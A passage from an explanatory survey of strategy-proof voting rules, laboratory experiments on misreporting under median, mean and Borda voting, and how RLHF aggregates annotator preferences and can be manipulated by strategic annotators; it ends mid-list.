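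Lederer shows that rules of this kind cannot do much better if they use only how often voters rank each alternative in each place. He also proves that when voters may be nearly indifferent between their top two alternatives, no efficient rule that protects them can guarantee an alternative a chance of winning much above its share of first places.

### Lotteries that respect majority winners

Both of Lederer's rules can fail to elect a majority winner that fewer than half of the voters rank first. Requiring a lottery rule to elect every majority winner is much more demanding, as the cycle among a, b and c shows. Suppose that every voter's values follow the same scale, so that, for example, all voters assign the same value to their second choice.

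When the three ballots form a cycle, each voter can make their second choice win for certain by ranking it first. For nobody to gain by doing this, the lottery used at the cycle must be worth at least as much to each voter as their second choice. Every alternative comes first on one ballot, second on another and last on the third, so the lottery's average value to the three voters is the average of a first, a second and a last choice. The second choice can therefore be worth at most halfway between the best and the worst.

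The three lies in the first table do the opposite, with each voter giving up a guaranteed second choice for the lottery. For none of them to gain, the second choice must be worth at least halfway between the first and last choices. Both requirements hold only if it is worth exactly halfway.

For three alternatives and voters with such evenly spaced values, Lederer proves that a rule is strategy-proof if it elects the majority winner when there is one and otherwise gives each alternative a one-third chance. When no two alternatives tie, every strategy-proof lottery rule that elects majority winners gives this same result. These results do not cover the voter from the earlier example, whose values of 10 for c, 1 for b and 0 for a are not evenly spaced.

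With four or more alternatives, not even evenly spaced values help. Lederer shows that the value of the second choice would have to be at or below the midpoint between the best and worst values, while the value of the second-to-last choice would have to be at or above it. No values meet both requirements, since the second choice is worth more than the second-to-last. The result holds for five voters, seven voters, and nine or more voters.

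*Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) takes a more lenient approach, in which a lie succeeds only if it raises the voter's expected value under all values that fit their ranking. Some lottery rules that always elect the majority winner pass this test. One example is to draw from all alternatives with equal chances when there is no majority winner:

- Replacing a majority winner with the draw is better under all values only if that winner is the voter's last choice. Nobody can dislodge an alternative that they already rank last.
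- Replacing the draw with a certain winner is better under all values only if that winner is the voter's favourite. Nobody can add support for an alternative that they already rank first.

This test is a poor guide to actual behaviour if voters know how strongly they feel. The voter with values of 10, 1 and 0 would still lie, but that lie does not count under the test because it might leave another voter with the same ranking worse off.

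### Returning several winners

A rule can also return a set of alternatives and leave the final choice for later. The *top cycle*, also called the Smith set, is the smallest set whose members each beat every alternative outside it. If there is a majority winner, the top cycle contains only that alternative.

In *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, Brandt and Lederer (2021) proved that the top cycle is the only strategy-proof rule that satisfies three conditions. The chosen set must depend only on the majority margins, every set of alternatives must be chosen at some profile, and copying the whole electorate must not change the chosen set.

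Their theorem uses a definition of strategy-proofness based on work by Peter Fishburn. A lie succeeds only if every alternative it adds to the set is better for the voter than everything in the old set, and every alternative it removes is worse than everything in the new set. When the voter with c b a creates the cycle, the result grows from b alone to all three alternatives. The lie adds c, which the voter prefers to b, but it also adds a, which the voter likes less, so it does not count as a manipulation. By this definition, groups cannot manipulate the top cycle either.

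The top cycle can include an alternative that every voter likes less than another. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives a b c d, b c d a and c d a b. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to a, so the top cycle contains all four, although everyone prefers c to d. Brandt and Lederer regard this as the rule's main disadvantage but expect it to be rare, since most elections have a majority winner. An organiser can avoid it by removing every such alternative before computing the top cycle, and the rule remains strategy-proof. Removing them afterwards makes the rule manipulable.

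Strategy-proofness is harder to achieve when a rule must select a small set of winners. With an odd number of voters, the top cycle has either one member or at least three. Kelly and Campbell (1998), in *Incompatibility of strategy-proofness and the Condorcet principle*, found that a strategy-proof rule that selects one or two alternatives cannot satisfy a weak form of the requirement to respect majority winners. Campbell and Kelly (1999), in *A Democracy Principle and Strategy-Proofness*, found the same conflict when an alternative that more than half of the voters rank first must be the only winner.

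Even with larger sets, the result depends on what voters know about the final choice. Fishburn's definition makes sense if voters don't know how the organiser will choose from the set. If they know that a chairperson will pick c from the cycle, the whole procedure is a rule that elects c there, and the third voter gains by lying. If they know that the organiser will draw lots with equal chances, voters who value their second choice at less than halfway between their first and last choices still have a reason to create a cycle. Brandt and Lederer also cite a theorem by Stephen Ching and Lin Zhou about a stricter requirement, that the honest result must be at least as good, in Fishburn's sense, as any result a voter could get by lying. Only dictatorial rules and rules with a constant result meet it.

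## Checking whether people report truthfully

Voters may misreport even under a strategy-proof rule, either because a false report leaves them no worse off or because they don't realise that they can't gain from one. In laboratory experiments, people often misreport under both the median and the mean, but their false reports change the result much less under the median.

Researchers can measure honesty in a laboratory because they assign preferences through payments. A participant who earns the most when the result is 60 has 60 as their favourite outcome, so any other report is false.

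### The median and the mean on a line

Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, had 135 students at the University of Cyprus choose whole numbers from 1 to 100 in groups of five. Each student earned 100 points minus the distance between the group's result and their own favourite, and received one euro for every 80 points from ten randomly drawn rounds. A third of the students used the mean and a third used the median. The rest used the Olympic mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the others.

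The students played about 80 rounds and knew the favourites of everyone in their group. During each round they could see the others' current votes and the resulting payoffs, and they could change their own vote until time ran out. The same sets of favourites occurred under all three rules.

| Average distance, in points | Mean | Olympic mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vote and favourite, all voters | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
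| Voter with the middle favourite | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| Voters with the second and fourth favourites | 22.5 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| Voters with the lowest and highest favourites | 18.7 | 16.8 | 18.6 |
| Between the result and the honest result | 8.5 | 9.4 | 2.3 |

Under the median, the voter with the middle favourite, whose report matters most, was nearly honest. The voters at the two ends misreported about as much as they did under the mean. But a voter who wants 90 and reports 100 does not move the median, so the results stayed close to what honest reports would have produced.

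Sports judges and statisticians often use trimmed averages, such as the Olympic mean, to limit the effect of extreme reports. Here, trimming one report at each end made no significant difference to the average misreport. Louis and colleagues explain this with a theorem about trimmed averages other than the median. If no group of voters would jointly want to change its reports, then all voters but at most one report one end of the scale or the other. The result matches that of a generalised median with honest reports. For the Olympic mean with five voters and a scale from 0 to 100, the fixed points of that generalised median are 0, 33⅓, 66⅔ and 100.

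For the council whose favourite budgets are 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90, the Olympic mean of honest reports is 36⅔. If the three lower members report 0 and the two upper ones report 100, the Olympic mean falls to 33⅓. In the experiment, results under the averages lay between the predictions for honest and exaggerated reports, with a weight of about 77% on the exaggerated prediction. The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (2023), concludes that exaggeration persists at all but the most extreme levels of trimming.

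### Dividing a budget among three projects

In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) gave participants a harder task. In Karlsruhe, 120 people in groups of five divided 100 units among three projects. Participants earned more the closer the result was to their favourite division, from about 14 cents to 2 euros a round. They first played five rounds knowing only their own favourite, then three knowing everyone's.

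Half of the groups used the mean. The others used a *normalised median*, which takes the median for each project and scales the three medians so that they add up to 100. The scaling makes this rule manipulable. In one set of favourites, the medians were 10, 10 and 60, which scale to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. The participant who wanted 20, 20 and 60 could get exactly that by reporting 35, 35 and 30, because the medians would then be 10, 10 and 30. None of the participants in this position found this manipulation.

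Only 19% of reports under the normalised median were exactly honest, compared with 6% under the mean. Under the mean, participants reported honestly less often as they gained experience. When they knew only their own favourite, the share of honest reports fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth.

These percentages are low partly because a report that was one unit off counted as false, and there are 5,151 ways to divide 100 whole units among three projects. The results of the votes are more informative than these percentages. When participants knew everyone's favourites, 24% of the results under the normalised median were exactly what honest reports would have produced, compared with none under the mean. In the same rounds, 89% of the results under the normalised median were efficient, compared with 65% under the mean. Average earnings were also higher under the normalised median,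 whether or not participants knew the others' favourites.

### False reports that cost nothing

Many participants had no reason to report their exact favourite. In *Voting over Resource Allocation*, Rollmann gives the example of three members of a volleyball team who decide by the median how much of 100 euros to spend on balls. Their favourite amounts are 25, 40 and 65. Honest reports give 40, but so do reports of 10, 40 and 70. In both cases, nobody can gain by changing their own report. Economists call such a combination of reports an *equilibrium*. The median has many equilibria besides the honest one, since the outer two members can report anything on their own side of 40.

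Puppe and Rollmann's data fit this explanation. About 60% of the reports under the normalised median were best replies to honest reports by the others, although only 19% were honest. When participants knew everyone's favourites, the participant in each group whose report mattered most was honest 42% of the time, while the others were honest 19% of the time. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had misreported to "irritate the others" in the rounds without this information. Puppe and Rollmann add that Block's earlier experiment, which compared the mean and the median on a single line, also found that people tended to misreport when honesty would have done just as well.

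Some equilibria are harmful. If all three team members report 0, the team buys no balls, although each of them wants some. Nobody can change this alone, because the other two reports keep the median at 0. Cason, Saijo, Sjöström and colleagues (2006), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, point out that many strategy-proof procedures have a continuum of equilibria. Some economists therefore require, in addition to strategy-proofness, that every equilibrium lead to the same result as honesty. *Secure Implementation* shows that a Groves mechanism can meet this standard when preferences are single-peaked. In such a mechanism, people make or receive payments that depend on what the others report, so an organiser who cannot charge voters cannot use it.

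The bad equilibria seem to be a small danger in practice. Puppe and Rollmann conclude that these equilibria played no role in their experiment. Reporting 0 is harmless to someone who wants 40 only if they are sure the others will also report 0. If one of the others reports 65 instead, reporting honestly makes the outcome 40, while reporting 0 makes it 0.

Even misreports that don't change the median make the ballots less reliable for other uses. A council that took its members' reported budgets as their true opinions would overestimate how much they disagree. The ballots would also be poor evidence for choosing fixed points for the next vote.

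### Making it obvious that honesty is safe

A voter may also misreport because they don't see why honest reporting is safe under the median rule. A council member who wants a budget of 60 knows that an honest report might lead to 10, and that a report of 100 might lead to 60. To see that exaggeration never helps, they have to hold the other four reports fixed, compare the outcomes of their own two reports, and repeat this for every combination the others might submit.

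In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li defined a stricter condition that makes this reasoning unnecessary. A procedure is *obviously strategy-proof* if, at any point where a voter could first depart from honesty, the worst result they could get by staying honest is at least as good for them as the best result they could get by departing. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if at least one such procedure produces its results. In tests with auctions and the allocation of prizes, Li found that people were more likely to choose their best strategy when the procedure met this condition.

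Majority voting is not obviously strategy-proof, even with two options. Suppose three voters are deciding between a and b, and the organiser may ask them any questions in any order. The first voter to reveal a preference cannot decide the outcome alone, so both options can still win after either answer. If this voter prefers a, honesty may still lead to b and a lie may still lead to a. Sophie Bade and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that unanimity is the only supermajority requirement that is obviously strategy-proof. The organiser can ask the voters in turn whether they insist on the status quo, and stop at the first yes. A yes guarantees the status quo, so a voter who wants it can secure it by answering honestly, and a voter who wants change cannot gain by lying.

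Majority rule on the Condorcet domain fails for the same reason, since the domain includes every profile with an odd number of voters who each rank the alternatives either a b c or b a c.

The argument also determines which of Moulin's rules pass when the options are a finite list of amounts, all of them can win, and voters count equally. If every favourite is one of two neighbouring amounts, the rule is a vote between the two with some quota, which must be either one vote or all votes. Quotas never fall as the amount rises, so the quota must be one vote up to some amount and all votes above it. All the fixed points are therefore at that amount. The ordinary median of three or more voters therefore fails. The rules that pass are the ones that Arribillaga and Massó found to be least manipulable when preferences are not single-peaked.

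Suppose that the council puts all four fixed points at 40, considers budgets in steps of 10, and has members who want 50, 60, 60, 80 and 90. The chair can proceed as follows:

1. The chair asks one member whether they want less than 40, exactly 40 or more. If the answer is "exactly 40", the budget is 40. This member wants 60 and says "more".
2. At 40, the chair asks each member in turn whether to stop. Anyone who wants 40 or less would say yes. Nobody does.
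3. The chair moves up to 50 and asks again. The member who wants 50 says yes, and the budget is 50.

If the first member had answered "less", the chair would have moved down from 40 in the same way.

If the member who wants 60 answers honestly in step 1, the budget will be between 40 and 60, while any other answer leads to 40 or less. In step 2, asking to stop gives 40, and continuing gives at least 40 and at most 60, because the member can stop the process at 60. This member never has to guess what the others will do.

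The same rule with sealed ballots is strategy-proof but not obviously strategy-proof. A voter who honestly reports 60 might get 40, if somebody else wants 40, while reporting 50 might give 50.

The drawback of this clarity is that any one member can hold the budget at 40. More rules are obviously strategy-proof if voters need not count equally. Bade and Gonczarowski describe them as dictatorships with safeguards against extremism, in which one voter chooses and the others can block choices that go too far. Pablo Arribillaga, Jordi Massó and Alejandro Neme also characterised the obviously strategy-proof rules with full range on a line. An organiser who wants to use the ordinary median instead has to explain to voters why it is safe to report truthfully. In the Cyprus experiment, the live display of payoffs partly explained this, because students could try different votes and see the results.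 That may be one reason the middle voters were so honest.

### How often people exploit a manipulable rule

Strategy-proofness would matter less if people seldom manipulated voting rules. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, tested whether people manipulate the Borda count. In Bonn, 144 people voted in committees of three, giving 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to four alternatives. The assigned rankings were a b c d, b a c d and c b a d. If everyone votes honestly, b wins with 10 points to 9 for a, 8 for c and 3 for d.

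The first member knew the others' preferences and could elect a by reporting a d c b, which would cut b to 8 points and raise this member's payment from 2.70 to 4.20 euros. In half of the sessions, the member also saw the other two ballots before voting.

| What the first member knew | Share who manipulated when they could |
|---|---|
| The others' preferences | 11% and 17%, in two versions of the payments |
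| The others' preferences and ballots | 50% and 52% |

Among the members who knew only preferences, 47% instead moved *b*, their second choice, into first place. *b* would have won anyway if the others had voted honestly, but these members wanted a larger margin in case somebody voted unexpectedly. Under the successful manipulation, *a* would lead both *b* and *c* by only one point, so a single unexpected ballot could elect *c*. Ranking *b* first would give *b* a three-point lead.

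Members who knew nothing about the others reported honestly about 75% of the time. Kube and Puppe suspected that the dishonest reports might be attempts to confuse an informed member, so they tested another 96 people in a version where everyone knew that nobody was informed. Members in the same two roles still reported honestly only about 73% of the time. Participants' answers suggested they felt that, having come to the laboratory, they should do more than copy out their assigned preferences. Some of the misreporting in the median experiments may have the same cause.

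Exaggeration was far more common under the mean than manipulation was under the Borda count. Under the mean, a voter who wants more than the likely result only has to report a larger number. Under the Borda count, whether a lie helps the voter depends on the other ballots, and it can backfire. So knowing that a rule can be manipulated is little help in predicting how often people will manipulate it. An organiser should also consider how easy the lie is to find and what voters will know when they vote.

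### From the laboratory to a large electorate

Kube and Puppe regard their figure of about half as an upper bound for real elections, which are more complex and where voters know less. That is reasonable for voters who act alone, but a party with good polling can work out which false votes would help it and tell its supporters how to vote, so they need not do the research or calculation themselves. These experiments did not let participants organise like this.

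Group size also changes the incentives. In a group of five, one voter has the middle favourite, so a careless report often matters. In an electorate of 100,000, almost nobody can move the median. Every voter can move the mean, but raising a report from 60 to 100 adds only 0.0004 to it. When each person has so little effect on the result, habit, campaign advice and the wording of the ballot may influence reports more than any calculation about the rule.

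Individual mistakes with small effects can still add up. If 10% of the electorate want less than the median amount but mistakenly report more than most others do, the median rises to the 60th percentile of voters' true favourites. Strategy-proofness does not protect against errors in the same direction, and we cannot tell from a few dozen groups of students how common such errors would be among the public.

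The payments in these experiments also made participants' preferences single-peaked, which is the assumption an organiser most needs to check outside the laboratory. None of the experiments described here tests majority rule with three or more alternatives on the Condorcet domain. Tests of the median rule are the closest substitute, but naming one amount is easier than ranking a long list of candidates.

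Votes on real budgets avoid the artificial payments, but the researcher doesn't know what people truly want. Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, compared the mean and the median in a vote that divided real money between two public projects, mainly to study turnout. To measure honesty in such a vote, researchers have to ask people separately for their true favourite, and voters may misreport that too.

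## How AI training combines preferences, and how it can be manipulated

Developers who train an AI system on people's judgements are using a voting rule, even if they never chose one. Under ideal conditions, the most common training method ranks a model's possible answers by their Borda scores, so people can sometimes gain by giving false judgements. If developers first take a majority vote on each pair of answers, training favours the majority winner instead, but people may still gain by lying. Researchers have designed methods that are strategy-proof or nearly so, but these do badly in the worst case or need assumptions much like separable preferences.

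### Voters, options and ballots

Value specification means deciding which behaviour, principles or trade-offs to train an AI system to follow. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) writes the system as a function f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is a user's request, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the system's response. For a fixed request, the stakeholders are the voters and the possible responses are the alternatives. Stakeholders can include everyone the system affects, including the general public. The company that builds the system is not a stakeholder, because it decides how f works.

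In practice, the voters are mostly annotators, whom a developer asks to judge a model's answers. What they vote on can vary:

| What people decide | What each person submits | How a rule can combine the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Which answers are better | Choices between two answers at a time | Give every answer a score |
| Which criteria a system must meet before release | Approvals or rankings of criteria | Select a small set |
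| How much bias is acceptable | A number | Take a median |

Some developers train models to follow a written list of principles. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that such a list comes from combining people's views, and that someone must still decide what to do when two principles conflict.

Choices between two answers are the most common ballot because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to describe one. Annotators may also rank several answers, which the developer then splits into pairs. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons. If the developer pools all comparisons, an annotator who labels twice as many as another has roughly twice the weight.

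### From comparisons to Borda scores

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, turns such comparisons into a model's behaviour in three steps:

1. The model produces several answers to a prompt, and annotators say which of two answers they prefer.
2. The developer fits a *reward model*, which gives every answer a numerical score, to these choices.
3. The developer trains the original model to give answers with high rewards, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour.

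The second step usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a randomly drawn annotator prefers answer y to answer z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)). Here r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so the probability is 50% if the rewards are equal and about 73% if y's reward is one point higher. The model makes sense if annotators share one opinion and sometimes make mistakes. If they disagree, a single reward for each answer has to combine their opinions.

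Halpern and colleagues show how the fit combines them. Let D be the distribution from which the developer draws the answers to compare, and let P(y ≻ z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. The Borda score of y is

Borda(y) = E_{z∼D}[P(y ≻ z)],

which is the chance that a random annotator prefers y to a random competing answer. Suppose the developer knows these shares for every pair, and the reward model can give each answer any reward. At the best fit, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

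Borda(y) = E_{z∼D}[σ(r(y) − r(z))].

The fitted model therefore predicts the correct average success rate for every answer, though not necessarily the correct result for each pair. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for all answers, so an answer has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Take the earlier example in which three people rank a b c and two rank b c a, so b wins the Borda count although a is the majority winner. Suppose that these people are annotators who label every pair of answers. The third step changes the probability of each answer in proportion to e^(βr), where β measures how strongly the training favours high rewards. If all three answers were equally likely beforehand, the results are:

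| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points per annotator | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Fitted reward, with c set to 0 | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |
| Share of responses if β = 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Share of responses if β = 5 | 18% | 82% | under 0.1% |

The reward model predicts that 42% of annotators prefer a to b, but 60% actually do. Stronger training turns this small error into a large difference in behaviour.

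The result also depends on which answers the developer compares. Everyone prefers b to c, so b gets the highest reward if c makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn for comparison. If c makes up less than a fifth, a gets the highest reward. A language model often produces many wordings of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that these near-copies can change the rewards even when nobody's preferences change.

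The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. Critics object that this rewards blandness. The Borda count can also reward false labels. Suppose one of the three annotators who rank a above b and b above c falsely labels c as better than b. Then a and b get equal rewards. With β = 5, the share of a rises from 18% to about 50%, while the share of c rises only to 0.7%. The annotator gains from this lie unless they like b almost as much as a.

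### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

A developer can instead ask several annotators about each pair, keep only the majority's choice, and fit the rewards to these majority labels. Xiao, Shi and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) that this method ranks answers by how many others they beat head to head, known as the Copeland rule. This is because each share P(y ≻ z) becomes 1 or 0, so an answer's Borda score becomes a count of its majority wins. A majority winner has the most wins, so it comes first. In the example, a has two wins, b one and c none.

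This result relies on the idealised assumptions that every annotator has a complete ranking, that the developer learns the majority's choice for every pair, and that the reward model can give each answer any reward. Real reward models have to use the same parameters for many prompts and answers. Xiao and colleagues cite a result by Luise Ge and colleagues that the same procedure may fail to put a majority winner first if rewards must be linear in fixed features of the answers.

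If each label records the majority's preference, a majority winner never loses a comparison. Raising its reward then always improves the fit, so no finite reward is best. If the developer compares all pairs equally often, a small penalty on large rewards keeps them finite without changing their order.

Majority labels don't make the method strategy-proof. If three answers form a majority cycle, each wins once, so all three get the same reward. With strong training and equal starting probabilities, the model behaves much like the earlier rule that elects the majority winner if there is one and otherwise draws lots. Some voters can manipulate that rule by creating a cycle.

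Xiao and colleagues argue that developers usually pay only one annotator per comparison. Each label is then 1 or 0, so ordinary RLHF and the majority-label version are the same. An answer that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the highest reward, but these labels may not reflect what most people want. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a to b and 60% prefer a to c, and a different randomly drawn annotator judges each pair. Although a is the majority winner, it wins both recorded comparisons only 36% of the time.

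### How one annotator can ruin the result

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who want to influence how the trained model behaves. Each of k annotators labels n comparisons. Every answer has d known features, and each annotator values an answer by a weighted sum of these features, using their own weights. Annotators lie by labelling consistently as if they had different weights. The developer wants to maximise welfare, the average value that the annotators truly place on the model's answers.

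They first examine a method by Huiying Zhong and colleagues, which estimates each annotator's weights and then maximises a cautious estimate of average welfare. Suppose answer a scores 1/2 on both of two features, while answer b scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. One annotator cares only about the first feature and another only about the second, each with weight 1. With honest labels, a wins by a total of 1 to 3/4. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature, with weight −1, the total for a falls to 1/2 and b wins, which gives the first annotator 3/4 instead of 1/2.

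The damage can be much greater. Suppose there are eleven annotators and weights can be as high as 10. Ten annotators give accuracy a weight of 1 and care about nothing else. Answer a scores almost 10 for accuracy, so its total value to them is almost 100. The eleventh annotator cares only about style, with weight 1. Answer b scores 0.1 for style and 0 for accuracy. It also scores under 10 for emojis, which nobody cares about, but this is slightly higher than a's accuracy score. If the eleventh annotator claims to give emojis a weight of 10, b wins, and the total true value falls from almost 100 to 0.1.

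Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single liar can destroy almost all the welfare in this way, however many honest annotators there are. This worst case requires the others' weights to be small. If the ten honest annotators each gave accuracy a weight of 10, the eleventh could not outweigh them.

### The cost of exact strategy-proofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with k annotators, no strategy-proof RLHF method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, however much data it uses. With ten annotators, the limit is 10%.

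The proof turns every possible profile of rankings into an RLHF problem with a single prompt. Each answer has its own feature, so weights on features can express any ranking. Annotators value their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and all others at almost 0. A strategy-proof method for choosing an answer would then be a strategy-proof voting rule on all profiles. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule must be a dictatorship or allow at most two answers to win.

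Both possibilities can lead to low welfare:

- Under a dictatorship, suppose the dictator ranks a first and b second, while everyone else ranks b first and a last. The dictatorship picks a, with a total value of about 1, although b is worth almost k.
- If only two answers can win, everyone may value both at almost nothing.

Lotteries don't improve the bound. Suppose each annotator has a different favourite but all share a second choice. Picking one annotator at random and choosing their favourite yields a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice yields almost k.

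The bound therefore depends on preferences being unrestricted. The assumption that values are linear in the features does not restrict the rankings here, because every answer has its own feature. If the answers differed only in length and the annotators had single-peaked preferences over length, the median would be strategy-proof. With at least three annotators, it would choose b in the dictatorship example if a were the shortest answer and b the next shortest. But the median does not always achieve high welfare, because it uses only the annotators' favourites and so can follow a majority with weak preferences over a minority with strong ones.

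### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is approximately strategy-proof if annotators' preferences and the model's possible behaviour have enough structure:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from their labels.
2. For each annotator, find all the weights that are reasonably consistent with those labels.
3. Take one possible set of weights for each annotator and compute the median for every feature. Repeat this for all combinations to get a set of possible medians.
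4. For each way the model could behave, calculate its lowest average value under any of these medians.
5. Choose the behaviour for which this lowest value is highest.

The method is called pessimistic because of the fourth step. With high probability, an annotator can gain at most about κ√(d/n) by lying, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. The number κ is small if the annotator's comparisons provide information about every way the model might behave. If κ stays the same, four times as many comparisons per annotator halve this limit.

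If annotators are honest, or follow a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do, the welfare loss is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), where the second term also depends on how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. As the number of annotators (k) grows, the first term falls but the second rises. If k doubles, each annotator must label four times as many comparisons (n) to keep the second term the same, so the total number of labels grows eightfold.

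These guarantees require the model's possible average feature scores to form a *hyperrectangle*, a box in any number of dimensions, so the developer must be able to raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best behaviour for any set of weights then maximises each feature with a positive weight and minimises each feature with a negative one. With exact estimates and an odd number of annotators, the method therefore decides each feature by majority vote, and lying cannot help for the same reason as in separate votes on separable questions. The guarantee is only approximate because estimation errors can change the sign of a median.

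The box is a strong assumption. If thorough answers have to be longer, the developer can't both maximise thoroughness and minimise length, and the vote on one feature affects what is possible for the other.

The welfare guarantee also relies on the median weight approaching the mean weight as more annotators join. This fails if opinions are lopsided. Suppose two thirds of annotators give a feature a weight of 1 and one third give it a weight of −3. The median is 1, so the method maximises the feature, but the mean is −1/3, so minimising the feature would give higher welfare. Adding annotators in the same proportions changes neither the median nor the mean.

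### Averaging people's priorities

Another approach is to average everyone's weights. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this for the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyse the proposal for a population split into a majority and a minority, where everyone in the same group has the same weights.

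They treat each group's weights as an arrow of length 1 whose direction shows the group's priorities. The car follows the direction of the average arrow. If the two options in a dilemma are equally likely to differ in any direction, the share of dilemmas on which the groups disagree is the angle between their arrows divided by 180°. The minority wins a share of these disputes equal to the angle between the majority's arrow and the average arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

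For a minority of 30%, honest reports give these results:

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and it does worst when the groups disagree most.

Strategic reporting makes this worse for the minority. Whatever arrow the minority reports, the majority can tilt its own report the other way until the average points exactly where the majority wants. The minority's best reply is to report an arrow at right angles to the average, but the majority can cancel this too. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever there is an equilibrium in which neither group randomises its report. For a minority of 30%, such an equilibrium exists if the angle between the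 groups is less than about 155°. At larger angles, whatever the groups report, at least one would do better by changing its report.

These results treat each group as a single player who knows the other group's report. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members don't need to collude if they know the direction of the average and the size of each group. Real annotators may not know either of these.

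Taking the median for each feature would make the mechanism strategy-proof in this setting. But the majority would win every dispute, even if everyone reported honestly, because more than half of the population reports the same weights. Using the weights of one person chosen at random is also strategy-proof, and it gives a 30% minority a 30% chance of deciding. Feffer and colleagues report the objection that this leaves too much to chance, especially for major decisions.

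### Voting on each choice separately

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that repeatedly chooses between two options. As before, each person values an option by a weighted sum of its features. For each choice z, let α_z be the first option's features minus the second's, and let p_z be the probability that the model picks the first. The model's *impact* is the average of α_z(p_z − 1/2) over all the choices it will face. A person's welfare, relative to random choices, is the sum of the impact's components, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature.

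This makes each person's welfare a sum over separate choices, like additive preferences over separate questions. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that any rule that decides each choice by its own vote is strategy-proof, as long as switching a vote to an option never makes that option less likely to be chosen. Examples include majority voting on each choice and letting a randomly drawn person decide each choice.

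A single model can match the average impact of these votes, or come as close as the developer likes, even if it cannot reproduce every result. Suppose majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and the model faces these three choices equally often. No set of rewards can score the winner higher in all three choices. The differences in features between winners and losers sum to zero over the cycle, so a model that chooses at random gives each person the same total welfare as the majority's choices would.

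Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that RLHF with pooled labels is strategy-proof if annotators' labels follow their preferences without random errors and if, after training, the model faces the same choices in the same proportions as the annotators did.

This seems to contradict the example in which an annotator gains by labelling c as better than b. The difference is what the model does after training. If it chooses between two answers at a time and faces each pair equally often, the lie changes its choices as follows:

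| The model chooses | After honest labels | After the lie |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 42% | 50% |
| a over c | 78% | 70% |
| b over c | 82% | 70% |

The liar, who ranks a first, b second and c third, gains on the first line but loses more on the other two. If the model instead chooses among all three answers and β is high, it seldom gives c with or without the lie, so those losses almost disappear and the liar gains overall. A chatbot that can give any answer is more like this second case, so the theorem gives little assurance about it.

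Strategy-proofness can reduce welfare here as well. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the possible welfare when a few people care strongly about something that most others mildly oppose. They found only limited losses in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the chatbot data, which cover 2,387 annotators, random dictatorship still left some people worse off than random answers would have, as did RLHF and the method that maximises total welfare.

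### Whether annotators lie strategically

None of these works documents annotators strategically giving false labels. Kleine Buening et al. and Feffer et al. prove what could happen but do not test it on people. Wojtowicz et al. use real choices, but they estimate people's preferences from those same choices, so they cannot tell who lied. To identify false labels, researchers would need to know the annotators' preferences from another source, as they do in laboratory experiments.

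In those experiments, few participants manipulated the Borda count when they could not see the other ballots. Annotators who don't see each other's labels are in a similar position, so few of them may manipulate their labels. They may also care little about the final model.

Other participants have more at stake. In an example from Bachmann and colleagues, several universities state preferences about a chatbot that helps school students find degree courses, and each wants a prominent place in the answers. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that contributors who understand the aggregation rule can influence its result through how they label and which comparisons they provide. They list how to protect against realistically sized coalitions with limited information as an open problem.

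## Whether the theorems justify majority rule for AI values

Campbell and Kelly's theorem suggests an argument for using majority rule to decide how an AI system should behave. The argument is valid, but its premises seldom all hold. When answers are open-ended, there may be no majority winner, and when options lie on a line, many other rules are also strategy-proof. The argument is strongest for a public vote on a short list of principles, where organised groups have reason to lie about their preferences. Even there, majority rule can override a minority with far more at stake, and someone has already decided who votes and on what.

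### The argument and its sources

Suppose that people must choose one of at least three options for an AI system's behaviour, that any of these options may win, and that everyone has a strict ranking. The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody should ever be able to gain by misreporting their preferences.
2. The profiles that can arise are exactly those with a majority winner.
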